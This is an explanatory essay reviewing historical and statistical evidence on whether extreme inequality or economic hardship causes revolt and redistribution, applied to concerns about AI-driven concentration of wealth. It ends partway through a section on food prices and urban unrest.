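# Does Extreme Inequality Lead to Revolt and Redistribution? The Historical Record and Its Bearing on Automated Economies

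## What is claimed, and what must be true for it to hold?

Economic inequality is the uneven division of income or wealth in a society. Many people believe that when a small group holds too much, the rest will revolt, or the rich will make concessions for fear of revolt, and wealth will spread out again. People who argue this usually cite the French Revolution of 1789, the Russian Revolution of 1917 or the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that crossed North Africa and the Middle East from late 2010. In 2026 people also use the idea to answer a newer worry, that artificial intelligence (AI) will leave most income and power with whoever owns the machines.

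### The claim in its current form

An October 2026 Arab News column by the political scientist Majid Rafizadeh is a typical example. He grants that AI will probably widen the gap between rich and poor for a while, since only a few countries and companies have the chips, electricity and engineers, but argues that the gap can't last because "Millions of people together have power." In his view, workers and voters can demand change, protest becomes more likely as the gap grows, and leaders who want a stable country have a reason to share the gains before protests begin. He appeals to history in general without naming a particular revolt or reform.

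The best-known popular version of the claim is Nick Hanauer's *The Pitchforks Are Coming... For Us Plutocrats* (2014). Hanauer, an internet billionaire and early investor in Amazon, warned his fellow rich Americans that no society can sustain such a rapid rise in inequality. He wrote that any highly unequal society will have either a police state or an uprising, and added, "There are no counterexamples. None." But an unequal police state can last, so his claim allows the outcome he says is impossible. He also sets no date ("It's not if, it's when"), so no period of peace, however long, could prove him wrong. The Week's *America is only half-primed for a violent revolution* replied that he was right to worry but had left out other conditions that a revolution needs.

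Gardels begins his 2026 Noema Magazine essay, *Extreme Inequality Presages The Revolt Against It*, with the line "When inequality is too vast to last, it doesn't", which is true by definition. He then makes a testable claim, that the longer and more extreme the concentration of wealth, the more extreme the remedy.

The dispute over automated economies depends partly on whether extreme inequality does lead to revolt and redistribution. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that workers have leverage today because they can withhold their work. They may lose that leverage in an automated economy, where machines can do nearly all the work that now earns people a wage. If sheer numbers would still force the rich to share, concentrated ownership of AI is a temporary problem. Otherwise, people need other protections before they lose their leverage.

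### Four steps

The claim sounds like a single statement, but it is a chain of four, and the evidence for each is different.

1. Inequality, or the desperation that often goes with it, produces mass unrest: riots, strikes, protests and uprisings by large numbers of people outside the elite. The elite is the small group that holds most of a society's wealth, political power or both.
2. The unrest wins, or it frightens the elite into giving way.
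3. Wealth then moves from richer to poorer people and stays with them.
4. All of this still happens once machines do the work and the policing.

The prediction fails if any one of its four steps fails. People in a very unequal country may not revolt. If they do, the army may suppress them. A revolt may bring down the government but leave the ownership of land and factories unchanged. And the whole sequence may have worked in the past only because rulers needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Even if each step is likely, the full sequence may be unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step had a 70% chance of happening once the earlier steps had happened. All four would then happen only about one time in four (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24).

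The argument that anger leads to redistribution rests on an unstated assumption that angry people want the rich to hand over money. *What is Work For?* (2026) discusses a puzzle in research on workers who lose out to new technology: theory predicts that they will demand more government spending and back left-wing parties, but many have voted for right-wing populists instead. Widespread discontent can therefore be aimed at something other than wealth.

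The word "revolution" is ambiguous too. A revolution is the overthrow of a government through mass mobilisation, and a social revolution also changes who owns property and which class rules. The sociologist Theda Skocpol, whose 1979 book *States and Social Revolutions* shaped the field, set out to explain only social revolutions. In *Revolutions Against the State*, Beck asks where that leaves failed attempts and revolutions that left society much as it was. Those cases are needed to work out how often revolts succeed and how often successful ones change who owns property.

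Redistribution can also happen without a revolt, through pre-emptive concession. An elite that fears losing everything may give up a part in advance. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, appealed to this motive in January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he urged billionaires to support a well-made tax on AI wealth, since otherwise "they'll inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob." In May, Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reported similar proposals. OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund and taxes on automated labour, Elon Musk wanted the federal government to send everyone a "high income" cheque, and Jeff Bezos thought that the lower half of earners should pay no federal income tax. Some money has also been committed. That same week, OpenAI's foundation pledged $250 million to help workers and communities through the disruption and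 to test ways of sharing AI's gains.

The concession route doesn't require an uprising, but the elite must still believe that unrest could come and could win. Redistribution can also happen without that fear. Axios reported that Californian unions had gathered more than 1.5 million signatures for a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth. If voters pass such a tax simply because they outnumber the rich, that is ordinary democratic redistribution. It supports the claim about revolt only if fear of revolt changed somebody's mind.

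### A society of 100 people

Any test of the claim needs a measure of inequality. The usual one is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything.

Suppose a society of 100 people has 1,000 coins. Ninety people have 3 coins each and the other ten have 73 each, so the poor group owns 27% of the wealth and the rich group owns 73%.

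The Gini is calculated from a curve showing the share of wealth that the poorest 10%, 20%, 30% and so on own between them. Under perfect equality, the curve is a straight diagonal. In this society, it reaches only 27% of the wealth at 90% of the people, then rises steeply to 100%. The Gini is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the whole area under the diagonal. The area under the curve is 0.1215 for the poorest 90% plus 0.0635 for the richest 10%, or 0.185, and the area under the diagonal is 0.5, so the Gini is (0.5 − 0.185) ÷ 0.5 = 0.63. When there are only two groups, with equality inside each, the Gini also equals the poor group's share of the population minus its share of the wealth, which here is 0.90 − 0.27 = 0.63.

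The example is fairly close to real life. By Gardels's figures, the richest tenth own nearly 60% of the wealth in Europe and 77% in Latin America. But real wealth is also uneven below the top tenth. The bottom half own 5% in Europe and 1% in Latin America. These shares imply a Gini of at least about 0.65 for Europe and 0.78 for Latin America, so Europe is slightly more unequal by this measure than the 100-person society, even though its top tenth own a smaller share.

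The Gini alone can't describe a society's class structure. A society in which 63 people own nothing and 37 share everything equally also has a Gini of 0.63, but its politics would surely be different, with far more destitution and a much larger group with property to defend.

Small changes to the example separate some ideas that the popular claim runs together.

| Version of the society | Each of the 90 has | Each of the 10 has | Gini |
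|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 coins | 73 coins | 0.63 |
| Everyone becomes ten times richer | 30 coins | 730 coins | 0.63 |
| War destroys half of what the ten own | 3 coins | 36.5 coins | about 0.47 |
| The state moves about 155 coins from the ten to the ninety | about 4.7 coins | about 57.5 coins | about 0.47 |

Inequality and poverty are different. If a decent life costs 20 coins, the tenfold growth in the second row ends poverty but leaves inequality unchanged. A society in which all 100 people have 3 coins is perfectly equal, but everyone in it is poor. "Desperate people revolt" and "unequal societies revolt" are therefore separate hypotheses, and one could be true without the other.

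The last two rows show the difference between levelling and redistribution. Levelling is any fall in measured inequality, including one caused by destroying rich people's property. Redistribution is a transfer of income or wealth from richer to poorer people, by seizure, tax or public spending. The Gini is the same in both rows, but only the transfer leaves the ninety with more than they had. According to Asia Times' summary, the economist Thomas Piketty attributes the fall in inequality after the Second World War to two world wars, a depression and large political reforms, a mixture of destruction and transfer. A fall in measured inequality therefore doesn't prove that poor people gained, let alone that they gained by revolting.

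It also matters whether a chart tracks income or wealth. Krugman, in *Will our Hyper-Gilded Age Usher in Genuine Populism?*, points out that some common measures of American income inequality have been roughly flat since the 1990s, while the concentration of wealth at the top has kept rising. A claim that inequality is rising may therefore be true of wealth but not of income.

### Famous revolts and quiet countries

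The main risk in reasoning from history about revolt is what social scientists call selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases because they had the outcome one wants to explain. People remember revolutions such as those of 1789 and 1917, and they rarely remember the years when very unequal countries had no uprising.

Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how misleading it can be to study only cases that share an outcome. Scholars had studied a handful of fast-growing economies, including Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, noticed that all kept labour unions weak, and concluded that controlling labour helps growth. Geddes rated labour repression in a much wider set of developing countries and found it just as common in the slow-growing ones.

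Geddes then turned to revolutions. Skocpol had argued, from France, Russia and China, that pressure from foreign powers sets off the crises that end in social revolution in countries with certain features, including self-governing peasant villages and a landed class with its own economic base. Geddes picked nine Latin American countries that she judged to have those features. She looked for wars in which a country was defeated and either invaded or stripped of territory, a harsher threat than France faced in the 1780s, and allowed twenty years for a revolution to follow. No revolution followed seven of these defeats. The exception was Bolivia, which lost a war in 1935 and had its revolution in 1952. Two more revolutions, in Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979, came without any such defeat.

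Geddes herself said that this was not a final disproof. Her count shows that defeat doesn't guarantee revolution and that revolution doesn't require defeat, but not whether defeat makes revolution more likely. Nine countries over some 160 years of independence make about seventy twenty-year periods. One revolution after eight defeats is a higher rate than two in the sixty-odd remaining periods, although a single case, Bolivia, is weak evidence. Claims about inequality need the same kind of comparison. One calm, unequal country disproves the claim that inequality always leads to revolt, but testing whether unequal countries revolt more often requires comparing the number of revolts per unequal country with the number per more equal country.

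Most research on revolution does not allow that comparison. Beck's 2017 survey of case selection covered 148 comparative studies of revolution published between 1970 and 2009. Twelve events made up 39% of all the cases studied, and Nicaragua's revolution alone appeared in 39 of the studies. Scholars gave any reason for their choice of cases in only 65 of the studies, and in nine of those they said they had included negative or counterfactual cases, meaning places where a revolution failed or never came.

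*Revolutionary Process of the 20th Century* lists Britain, Canada, Australia, the United States and the countries of northern Europe among those that had no revolution in that century. In Britain and Sweden, the richest tenth owned roughly nine-tenths of all wealth when the century began. Neither country had an uprising that overthrew the government, and it would be a stretch to call either a police state, so they look very much like the counterexamples that Hanauer said do not exist. They are evidence against the claim that extreme inequality leads to revolt. It could still have led to concessions, because both countries later built welfare states and fear of revolt may have been one of the reasons.

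### What each kind of study can show

The direct way to include unequal countries that stayed quiet is a cross-country comparison. Researchers record inequality and unrest in as many countries and years as they can, then check whether the two go together. This guards against choosing only the cases that fit the claim, as long as the set is broad. In Geddes's data on labour repression, the result depended on which countries were included. Differences in repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth among East Asian countries but only 7% across the developing world.

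Such a comparison is weak evidence about causes. A feeble, corrupt state might produce both inequality and riots, so the two would rise together without one causing the other. Revolts also change inequality, so the causation can run backwards. Researchers try to address this by comparing countries with similar income, population or type of government, but they can only adjust for what somebody has measured. A simple comparison of two variables can also hide a link that appears once researchers account for other factors, as Geddes noted about her own charts.

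A natural experiment is better at separating cause from coincidence. Researchers compare what happens in two similar places after an accident of nature or policy, outside the control of either, affects only one of them. One common version uses an instrumental variable, an outside event that changes the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause.

To test whether losing income makes farmers riot, researchers can use drought as an instrument, meaning a source of income loss that riots don't cause. Simply comparing poor districts with rich ones would mislead, because riots also make districts poor. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a drought cuts farm income by 10% and raises the yearly chance of a riot by 2 percentage points. Dividing 2 by 10 gives 0.2 percentage points of extra risk for each 1% of income lost. This estimate is right only if droughts affect riots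 only through income. If a drought also pushes herders onto farmers' land, or dries out the roads so that rebels can move faster, the estimate is off. Researchers usually have to argue that there are no such other effects, because the data can't fully settle the question.

Even a sound result of this kind applies narrowly. The drought study would be about the effect of sudden losses among farmers, which is very different from the effect of living for decades in a society with a Gini of 0.63. Weather and crop prices constantly shift incomes for reasons unrelated to politics. It is much harder to find an accident that makes a country more unequal and changes nothing else, so the effects of desperation can be easier to isolate than those of inequality. Neither method can test the last step of the claim, because no fully automated economy has ever existed. The closest substitutes are cases of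 past rulers who did not need most of their people's work or taxes.

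## Do more unequal societies have more revolts?

Political scientists have compared countries for over half a century without agreeing on whether the more unequal ones have more revolts. Some studies have found more violence in unequal countries, some have found no link, and a few have found less violence. A United Nations University review, *Revisiting the links between economic inequality and political violence* (2022), reported "surprisingly little agreement" on whether inequality causes political violence and especially on how. Researchers disagree partly because they have counted different things, including deaths, coups, riots and civil wars, and inequality could be linked to one of these without being linked to the others.

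### Early findings and early doubts

In *Inequality and Insurgency*, Muller and Seligson (1987) found that income inequality mattered more than unequal ownership of farmland in explaining the number of deaths from political conflict in each country. Many scholars in the 1980s thought that unequal landownership drove peasants to revolt. Muller and Seligson used the fullest collection of data on land and incomes then available. The link between income inequality and deaths held after they allowed for the government's repressiveness and use of force, the intensity of separatism and the level of economic development.

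The finding was later disputed on statistical grounds. Most countries have few or no deaths from political violence, while a handful have thousands, so Muller and Seligson had taken logarithms and fitted an ordinary regression line. In Wang, Dixon and colleagues (1993), *Inequality and Political Violence Revisited*, which presents both sides of the dispute, T. Y. Wang argued that this method is misleading for counts of events. Using a model designed for counts, Wang found no statistically significant effect of either income or land inequality. Semi-repressive governments and separatist movements explained the violence instead. Muller and Seligson, joined by William Dixon, replied with their own replications. Whichever method is right, a link that depends on the choice of regression model is weak evidence that inequality generally leads to political violence.

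*Income Distribution, Political Instability, and Investment* (Alesina and Perotti, 1996) tested whether unequal countries invest less because inequality causes unrest, which deters investors. Across 71 countries between 1960 and 1985, it found that inequality was linked to more instability, and instability to less investment. Both results held under different measures of instability. But the paper's index covered more than revolts, combining more and less violent kinds of unrest, including political murders and coups. A few army officers can carry out a coup without mass participation, so a country can score high on instability without a revolt by the poor.

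The political scientist Mark Lichbach reviewed research on economic inequality and political conflict in 1989 and found studies showing a positive link, a negative link and no link. The Pardee Center's *Economic Inequality and Political Conflict*, part of the manual for a computer model of global trends, quotes his conclusion that "robust" laws connecting the two "have not been discovered". The modellers left the relationship out of their model. They thought much of the confusion arose because political conflict includes protest, violence, instability and repression, which affect one another but are separate. A country with constant strikes but few deaths, for example, would rank high on one measure of conflict and low on another.

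### Greed against grievance

Around 2000, the debate shifted to civil war and to the idea that it depends on having the means to fight, which may be scarcer than anger. Inequality may give people a reason to want change, but joining a rebellion is dangerous, and those who stay home share in any gains if it wins.

Collier and Hoeffler (2002), in *Greed and Grievance in Civil War*, compared grievance and greed as explanations for civil wars from 1960 to 1999. They counted inequality, political repression, and ethnic and religious divisions as sources of grievance. Under greed they included factors that make rebellion profitable or help to finance it, such as raw material exports and a large population of emigrants. They concluded that greed explained the wars much better.

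In the version published in a journal in 2004, Collier and Hoeffler softened the contrast. They still found that inequality and other obvious grievances explained little and that economic variables explained considerably more, but they acknowledged that some of those variables could also reflect grievances. Low income is the clearest example, since a young man with no job has little to lose by joining a rebel army and also has plenty to be angry about. Collier, Hoeffler and Rohner gave motive even less weight in *Beyond greed and grievance* (2009). Their "feasibility" account holds that rebellion will occur wherever it is materially possible, whatever the rebels want.

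Fearon and Laitin (2002), in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, similarly argue that broad grievances are too common to distinguish the countries that go to war from those that don't. They found that standard measures of income inequality did not predict civil war. After accounting for income per person, they also found that ethnically and religiously diverse countries were no more prone to civil war than others. War was more likely under conditions that help guerrillas survive, including a poor and weak state, political instability, rough terrain and a large population.

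These results are consistent with poor people being angry. If most unequal countries contain enough angry people for a rebellion, but only a few have a state too weak to stop one, then the gap between rich and poor won't reliably predict where war starts. Inequality would then be a background condition rather than the trigger it is popularly claimed to be.

### What the null results could have missed

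Civil war may be the wrong thing to count. The Correlates of War Project, a standard source, includes only conflicts with more than 1,000 combat deaths in a year. It therefore leaves out a crowd that brings down a government in three weeks with little bloodshed, but includes a separatist war in a border province. Civil wars also do not always set poor against rich. The American Civil War began as a revolt by one of the country's richest property-owning classes, when slaveholding states seceded to protect slavery.

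Bartusevičius (2014), in *The inequality–conflict nexus re-examined*, looked instead at popular rebellions, armed conflicts in which large numbers of ordinary people take part. These are closer to what the popular claim predicts. He tested inequality of income and of education across whole populations, and found rebellion more likely where inequality was higher. Other work also suggests that the link with inequality depends on the type of conflict. *Relative Resources*, which tested ethnic wars, revolutions and genocides separately, found the role of inequality least clear for genocides. The political scientist Mark Beissinger finds that inequality is associated with social revolutions but not with urban civic revolutions, in which city crowds remove a government but leave the class order unchanged.

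The inequality data are also poor. Many developing countries have almost no income figures from before the 1980s, and household surveys tend to miss both the very poor and the very rich. Random errors in the data push an estimated effect towards zero. If half of the variation in recorded Ginis were random error, a simple comparison would show only about half of the true effect. Some countries with revolts may also be missing from the data, because a government that is losing control of its territory is unlikely to be running household surveys. A null result from such data may mean only that the study could not detect a modest effect.

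The third reply is that researchers measured the wrong inequality. The Gini compares individuals, but people usually fight as members of groups. Two countries with the same Gini can differ greatly in horizontal inequality, which is inequality between ethnic, religious or regional groups. In the earlier example of a society of 100 people, ten have 73 coins each and ninety have 3. If the society consists of two ethnic groups of 50 and each includes five of the rich, both groups average 10 coins per person. If all ten rich people belong to the first group, it averages 17 coins and the second averages 3. The Gini is 0.63 either way, but in the second case the poorer group can see that every rich person belongs to the other group.

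Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011), in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War*, combined maps of where politically relevant ethnic groups lived worldwide with estimates of local economic output to estimate how rich each group was relative to its country. In very unequal societies, both rich and poor groups fought more often than groups near the national average. This revived grievance as an explanation, but only the result for poor groups fits the popular claim that inequality drives the poor to revolt. A rich group that takes up arms may be trying to keep its wealth from the rest of the country.

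The Asia Foundation's *Inequality and Identity-Based Conflict* (2020) concluded from a long review that researchers can be certain only that economic and political inequality among ethnic groups, measured nationally, makes civil war more likely. The pattern can reverse for other types of conflict. *Inequality, elections, and communal riots in India* (Bulutgil and Prasad, 2022) found fewer riots where the gap between ethno-religious groups was wide and the gaps within them were narrow. *Inequality, Ethnicity and Civil Conflict* (Huber and Mayoral, 2015) used more than 200 surveys from 89 countries and found that inequality within ethnic groups is associated with more civil conflict. A possible explanation, drawn from earlier theory, is that a group with rich and poor members has both people who can pay for a fight and people poor enough to do the fighting.

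### The inequality that people see

These studies all use measured inequality, but people can only be angry about the inequality they notice. In 2009, the International Social Survey Programme showed people in 40 countries five diagrams of possible societies, ranging from a broad base with a thin neck to an upside-down pyramid, and asked which looked most like their own. Gimpelson and Treisman (2018), in *Misperceiving Inequality*, compared the answers with measured inequality. According to figures Econlib (2015) quotes from their work, 29% chose the diagram that best fitted incomes after taxes and benefits, compared with the 22.5% expected from random guessing. For incomes before taxes and benefits, 24% chose the best-fitting diagram, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In the United States, almost a quarter of respondents would not guess, Good Authority reported.

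Averaging answers across a country removes some of the individual error, but the resulting perceptions are still inaccurate. The correlation between the Gini implied by a country's answers and its actual Gini was only 0.37, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

Gimpelson and Treisman also found that perceived inequality was strongly correlated with demand for redistribution and with reports of conflict between rich and poor, while actual inequality was not. They argue that theories of revolution and redistribution should therefore focus on what people believe about inequality. A rise in the Gini from 0.40 to 0.50 can't anger people by seeming unfair if they don't notice it. It could still affect them in other ways, such as through rents or their children's prospects, even if they have no view of the national distribution.

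Beliefs about inequality could also be a result of discontent rather than its cause, since someone who is already angry with the rich may pick the most unequal diagram because of that anger. And telling an interviewer that rich and poor are in conflict is very different from taking part in political violence. *Poor Prospects—Not Inequality—Motivate Political Violence* (Bartusevičius and van Leeuwen, 2022) came closer to measuring action by using surveys in Africa to study people's readiness for such violence. Being poorer than others did not make people readier for it, but expecting their own situation to get worse did.

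### Riots in the laboratory

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides how unequal the players are and the players can see it. Abbink, Masclet and Mirza (2011), in *Inequality and Riots*, designed a two-stage game. In the first stage, players competed for shares of a prize, and the rules gave an advantaged group a larger share than a disadvantaged one. In the second, the members of each group could coordinate to cut the other group's earnings. This stage represented a riot, which also depends on enough people joining in at once.

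*Inequality and Riots* reports that conflict between groups of players fell as inequality between the groups rose, the opposite of what we would expect if inequality breeds revolt. The researchers suggested two reasons. Some players seemed to give up when they were far behind, and many cared strongly about how their earnings compared with other people's. Such players have a reason to attack if it could put them ahead, but less reason if the gap is too large for an attack to close.

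A team at University College London got the opposite result in an experiment it ran after the London riots of 2011. The Nuffield Foundation's *Social inequality leads to vandalism in experiments* reports that inequality could incite collective violence. The direction of the effect may therefore depend on the rules of the game. Both experiments also leave out most of what makes a revolt. The players were not hungry, faced no police, and knew they would go home at the end. In the game that Abbink and colleagues designed, an attack could only reduce what the other group had, so it could produce levelling but not redistribution. That game is most useful for suggesting that resignation is a plausible reason why a very unequal society might be quieter than a moderately unequal one.

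### Newer estimates

The most ambitious recent study supports the popular claim. Radatz and Baten's *Measuring Multidimensional Inequality and Its Impact on Civil War Outbreak* (2025) followed 193 countries from 1810 to 2010 and found that the risk of civil war rises consistently with inequality. To cover such a long period, it combined income data with the distribution of farmland and the spread of adult heights. Heights can indicate inequality because children who eat badly or lack medical care tend to grow up shorter. In the decades before the American Civil War, the height gap between unskilled workers and better-off groups grew from 1.6 to 3.0 centimetres, according to the University of Tübingen's *Economic inequality increases risk of civil war* (2025).

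Height inequality is a loose substitute for income inequality. In an earlier draft of the study (Radatz and Baten 2022, *Measuring Multidimensional Inequality and Conflict in Africa and in a Global Comparison*), the two correlated at 0.34. The data also cover less than "193 countries over 200 years" suggests. The draft's main regressions included between a quarter and a third of all possible country-decade combinations for most income levels, and only 13–15% for the poorest countries.

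Radatz and Baten use soil to argue that inequality causes war and doesn't merely accompany it. Sugar grows most profitably on large plantations, while wheat and rice suit small farms, so land that favours sugar tended to produce unequal societies. They therefore use the land's suitability for these crops as an instrument for inequality. They checked whether the soil might also affect civil war through raw material exports and found no sign of it. But sugar plantations also brought slavery, which left racial divisions and harsh governments that could lead to war by themselves. And because soil hardly changes over time, the method can at best explain why some countries are more violent than others, not what happens when inequality rises within one country.

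A better test compares each country with its own past. When Radatz and Baten did this in the draft, the estimated effect was almost the same size, but they conceded that it became less robust when they added other factors and lost part of their sample. They also separated wars over control of the central government, which are closest to revolutions, from wars over local issues. A typical increase in inequality had a clearly smaller effect on wars over the central government (8% of a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread) than on wars over local issues (13%).

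*Redistribution, income inequality, and conflict in developing countries* (Parsons and Rabhi, 2025) covers a shorter period and a wider range of unrest. In 93 developing countries between 1990 and 2021, more unequal incomes before taxes and benefits went with more internal conflict, from civil disorder to civil war. More redistribution went with less conflict, although the benefit shrank beyond a certain point. Past changes in redistribution helped to predict conflict, and past conflict also helped to predict redistribution. *Panel data analysis of internal conflict and income inequality*, which used data on 106 countries from 1988 to 2018, found that conflict also raised inequality directly in developing countries, though not in rich ones. Some of the link between inequality and unrest therefore probably exists because unrest raises inequality.

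More unequal societies probably have modestly more large-scale violence, and the early-2000s conclusion that there is no link now looks too strong. The evidence is strongest for inequality between ethnic groups. It is still unclear how much of the link is causal.

### The odds for a single country

A new civil war began in 11% of the country-decades studied in Radatz and Baten's 2022 draft. Their results imply about half a percentage point of extra risk per decade for each additional point of inequality on a 100-point scale. A country 9 points more unequal than average, which is one standard deviation in their data, would therefore have a risk of about 15.5% per decade, compared with 11% for an average country. Civil war would still be unlikely in such a country in any given decade.

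Over fifty years, the chance of at least one civil war would be about 57% in the more unequal country and 44% in the average one, if the risk stayed constant and each decade were independent of the last. The 57% figure gives only limited support to the claim that revolt will come eventually, because much of it is background risk that the average country also faces. The average is misleading too, because the 177 outbreaks in the draft took place in only 73 countries. Many stable countries face a risk far below 11% a decade, whatever their Gini.

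The study uses the same method for its most striking claim, that the risk of civil war in the United States has risen from 10% to 21%. Radatz and Baten base this figure on a rise in the American after-tax Gini from 27 in the 1970s to 48 in 2019, and they admit in a footnote to the draft that it rests partly on comparisons between countries. It assumes that the United States will respond to inequality much as other countries have over two centuries, though most of them were poorer and many had weaker states. The United States has had one civil war in those twenty decades, a rate of 5% per decade, which is half the risk that the model assigns to it even at its most equal.

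## Does economic desperation set off revolt?

Inequality has only a modest link with large-scale violence, but hardship might still drive people to revolt when they can no longer feed their families. Writers on revolution disagree about this too. Some expect misery to cause revolt, some think disappointment matters more, and some expect misery to prevent revolt.

### Misery, disappointment and exhaustion

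If people revolt because they are destitute and have nothing to lose, revolts should be most common in the poorest places and the worst economic years.

In his 1856 book on France before the revolution, Alexis de Tocqueville questioned the idea that economic desperation sets off revolt. France had been getting richer in the decades before 1789, and support for the revolution was strongest around Paris, where conditions had improved most. He argued that people put up with a hardship while it seems unavoidable and find it intolerable once they can imagine it ending.

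In 1962 the American political scientist James Davies developed a similar idea into a theory that revolution is most likely when a long period of improvement ends in a short, sharp reversal. For example, a family's income might grow by 3% a year for twenty years, from 100 coins to 181, then fall by 15% to 154. The family still earns about 50% more than when it started, but it expected another year of growth to bring 186 coins, so it feels 32 coins short. A family that has always earned 100 coins feels no such loss. The theory is called the J-curve because income on a graph climbs and then bends downwards, like a tipped-over J. Davies's main cases were Dorr's Rebellion (an armed campaign for wider voting rights in Rhode Island in the 1840s), the Russian Revolution and the Egyptian revolution of 1952.

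Davies also thought that lasting poverty made people resigned rather than rebellious. In 1969 the anthropologist Eric Wolf argued that landless labourers can rarely risk defying a landlord because they depend on him for their next meal, whereas peasants with some land of their own can hold out for longer. Hunger also weakens the will to act. During the Second World War, researchers at the University of Minnesota put 36 healthy volunteers on roughly half rations for six months. The men lost about a quarter of their weight and became listless, withdrawn and uninterested in almost anything but food.

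### Feeling deprived

Relative deprivation, unlike poverty, is the sense of having less than one deserves or expected. The sociologist Samuel Stouffer introduced the idea to explain odd results in wartime surveys of American soldiers. Pettigrew (2015), in *Samuel Stouffer and Relative Deprivation*, describes how military policemen were happier with their slow promotions than airmen were with their fast ones. Stouffer argued that policemen compared themselves with other policemen, while airmen saw many promoted colleagues around them.

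In *Why Men Rebel* (1970), the political scientist Ted Gurr explained political violence by relative deprivation, the gap between what people think they are entitled to and what they think they can get. The gap can widen when conditions get worse, when hopes rise, or when both happen together, as in the J-curve. But Gurr measured relative deprivation with national statistics such as trade, prices and growth. Pettigrew objects that these can't show what any individual felt, since well-off people can be dissatisfied and poor people content.

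*A Meta-Analytic Critique of Relative Deprivation* (Smith, Pettigrew and colleagues, 2012) therefore included only studies that had asked people directly how their situation compared with some standard. Of more than 860 studies, 210 qualified. The average correlation between relative deprivation and its supposed effects, which ranged from poor health to prejudice, was 0.106. For collective behaviour, which included protest and approval of political violence, it was 0.148.

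The correlation between feeling deprived and collective behaviour is weak, at 0.148. Differences in how deprived people feel account for about 2% of the variation in collective behaviour (0.148² = 0.022). If half of a population felt deprived and half of it protested, a correlation of 0.148 would mean that about 57% of those who felt deprived protested, compared with 43% of everyone else.

The correlation rose to about 0.23 in studies that used reliable questions, measured resentment as well as the size of the gap, and compared grievance and action at the same level, such as grievances about a whole group with action on its behalf. This fits the evidence that inequality between ethnic groups matters more than inequality between individuals. But a correlation of 0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Nearly all the data also came from surveys taken at a single point in time, so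 some respondents may have come to feel deprived because they had joined a protest.

The strength of the link also depends on beliefs and culture. Smith and Huo (2014) conclude that the size of a gap matters less than why people think it exists and whether they think anything can change it. *Cultural Values Moderate the Impact of Relative Deprivation* (Smith, Ryan and colleagues, 2018) found stronger effects in individualistic countries.

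The J-curve has held up less well as a general law. The sociologists David Snyder and Charles Tilly tested it on collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960 and, as Pettigrew reports, found no support for it. Davies also picked his cases because they were revolutions, the mistake Geddes warned about. Many sharp reversals do not lead to revolution. When American output fell by more than a quarter after 1929, voters replaced the government at an election.

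Still, disappointment explains some unrest that misery can't. Pettigrew points out that the American urban riots of the 1960s followed a period of economic and political gains for Black Americans, and that the better-off members of disadvantaged groups often protest more than the worst-off. The African surveys by Bartusevičius and van Leeuwen also fit this explanation, since they linked readiness for violence to poor prospects.

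### When incomes fall

In *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004) used rainfall as an instrument to test whether falling economic growth caused civil conflict in 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. Only 1% of cropland was irrigated in the median African country, so changes in rainfall affected national income. They defined civil conflict as fighting that involved the government and killed at least 25 people in battle in a year.

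A five-point drop in growth raised the chance of conflict in the following year by more than 12 percentage points. Conflict was under way in 27% of all country-years, so this increased the risk by roughly half. The effect was not significantly different in richer or more democratic countries. Miguel and colleagues suggest that a bad year leaves young men without work, which helps militias recruit them, and that African states were often too weak to stop this.

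Ciccone (2011), in a comment also titled *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, objected to measuring rainfall by its year-to-year change. Suppose a country normally gets 1,000 millimetres of rain. If it gets 800 after a normal year, rainfall has fallen by 20% and farmers suffer. If it gets 1,250 and then goes back to 1,000, rainfall has again fallen by 20%, but there has been no drought. Ciccone found that unusually wet years were behind the original result. Conflict was more likely two years after high rainfall, which is hard to explain by desperation over a failed harvest. In the newest data, he found no relationship between rainfall and conflict.

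Satyanath and Miguel (2011), in *Re-examining Economics Shocks and Civil Conflict*, replied that their finding also held when they used rainfall levels, and that rainfall had less effect on growth after 2000. If rainfall no longer changes incomes much, researchers can't use it to measure how incomes affect conflict, so the newer data are a poor test. This is a fair defence of the original idea, but the 12-point estimate is still in doubt.

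Better evidence comes from Colombia, where Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, tested two opposing effects of income on violence. Lower wages make fighting more attractive because recruits give up less by joining an armed group, which economists call the opportunity-cost effect. But higher income can also encourage fighting by giving armed groups more to seize, which is called the rapacity effect.

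Suppose a coffee picker earns 10 coins a week and an armed group can pay him 8. He stays on the farm. If a fall in coffee prices halves his wage to 5, he has a financial reason to join. He also has a reason to join if his wage stays at 10 but an oil boom lets the group extort enough to pay him 12.

Dube and Vargas compared how violence changed in places that produced a lot of a commodity and places that produced little when its world price moved. When coffee prices fell sharply in the 1990s, wages fell more and violence rose more in coffee-growing municipalities. When oil prices rose, local government revenue and violence both rose more in the oil region. Dube and Vargas report the same pattern in six other agricultural and natural resource sectors. A poor region can therefore become more violent because its people get poorer or because it has more wealth to steal.

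Neither effect requires the poor to be angry with the rich. In Colombia, for example, landowners helped finance many of the right-wing paramilitaries that fought left-wing guerrillas, so some of the poor men who took up arms were protecting the property of the rich.

### Food prices and budget cuts

In cities, hardship often takes the form of rising food prices. Bellemare (2015), in *Rising food prices, food price volatility, and social unrest*, used monthly international data from 1990 to 2011 to study whether food prices affect unrest. Because unrest can also push up food prices, he used natural disasters, which affect harvests, as an instrument for prices. He found that higher food prices led to more unrest, but more volatile prices did not. The result held for cereals alone and, as New Security Beat reports, after he allowed for the food crises of 2008 and 2010–11. But a flood can also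 cause protests for reasons other than food prices, such as late relief, which would distort the estimate.

Another objection is that the world food price index doesn't measure what consumers actually pay. An analysis for The Center for Climate & Security (2014) instead used the prices that consumers paid in 47 African countries, mostly in capitals and other cities. Sudden rises in these local prices also made urban unrest more likely.

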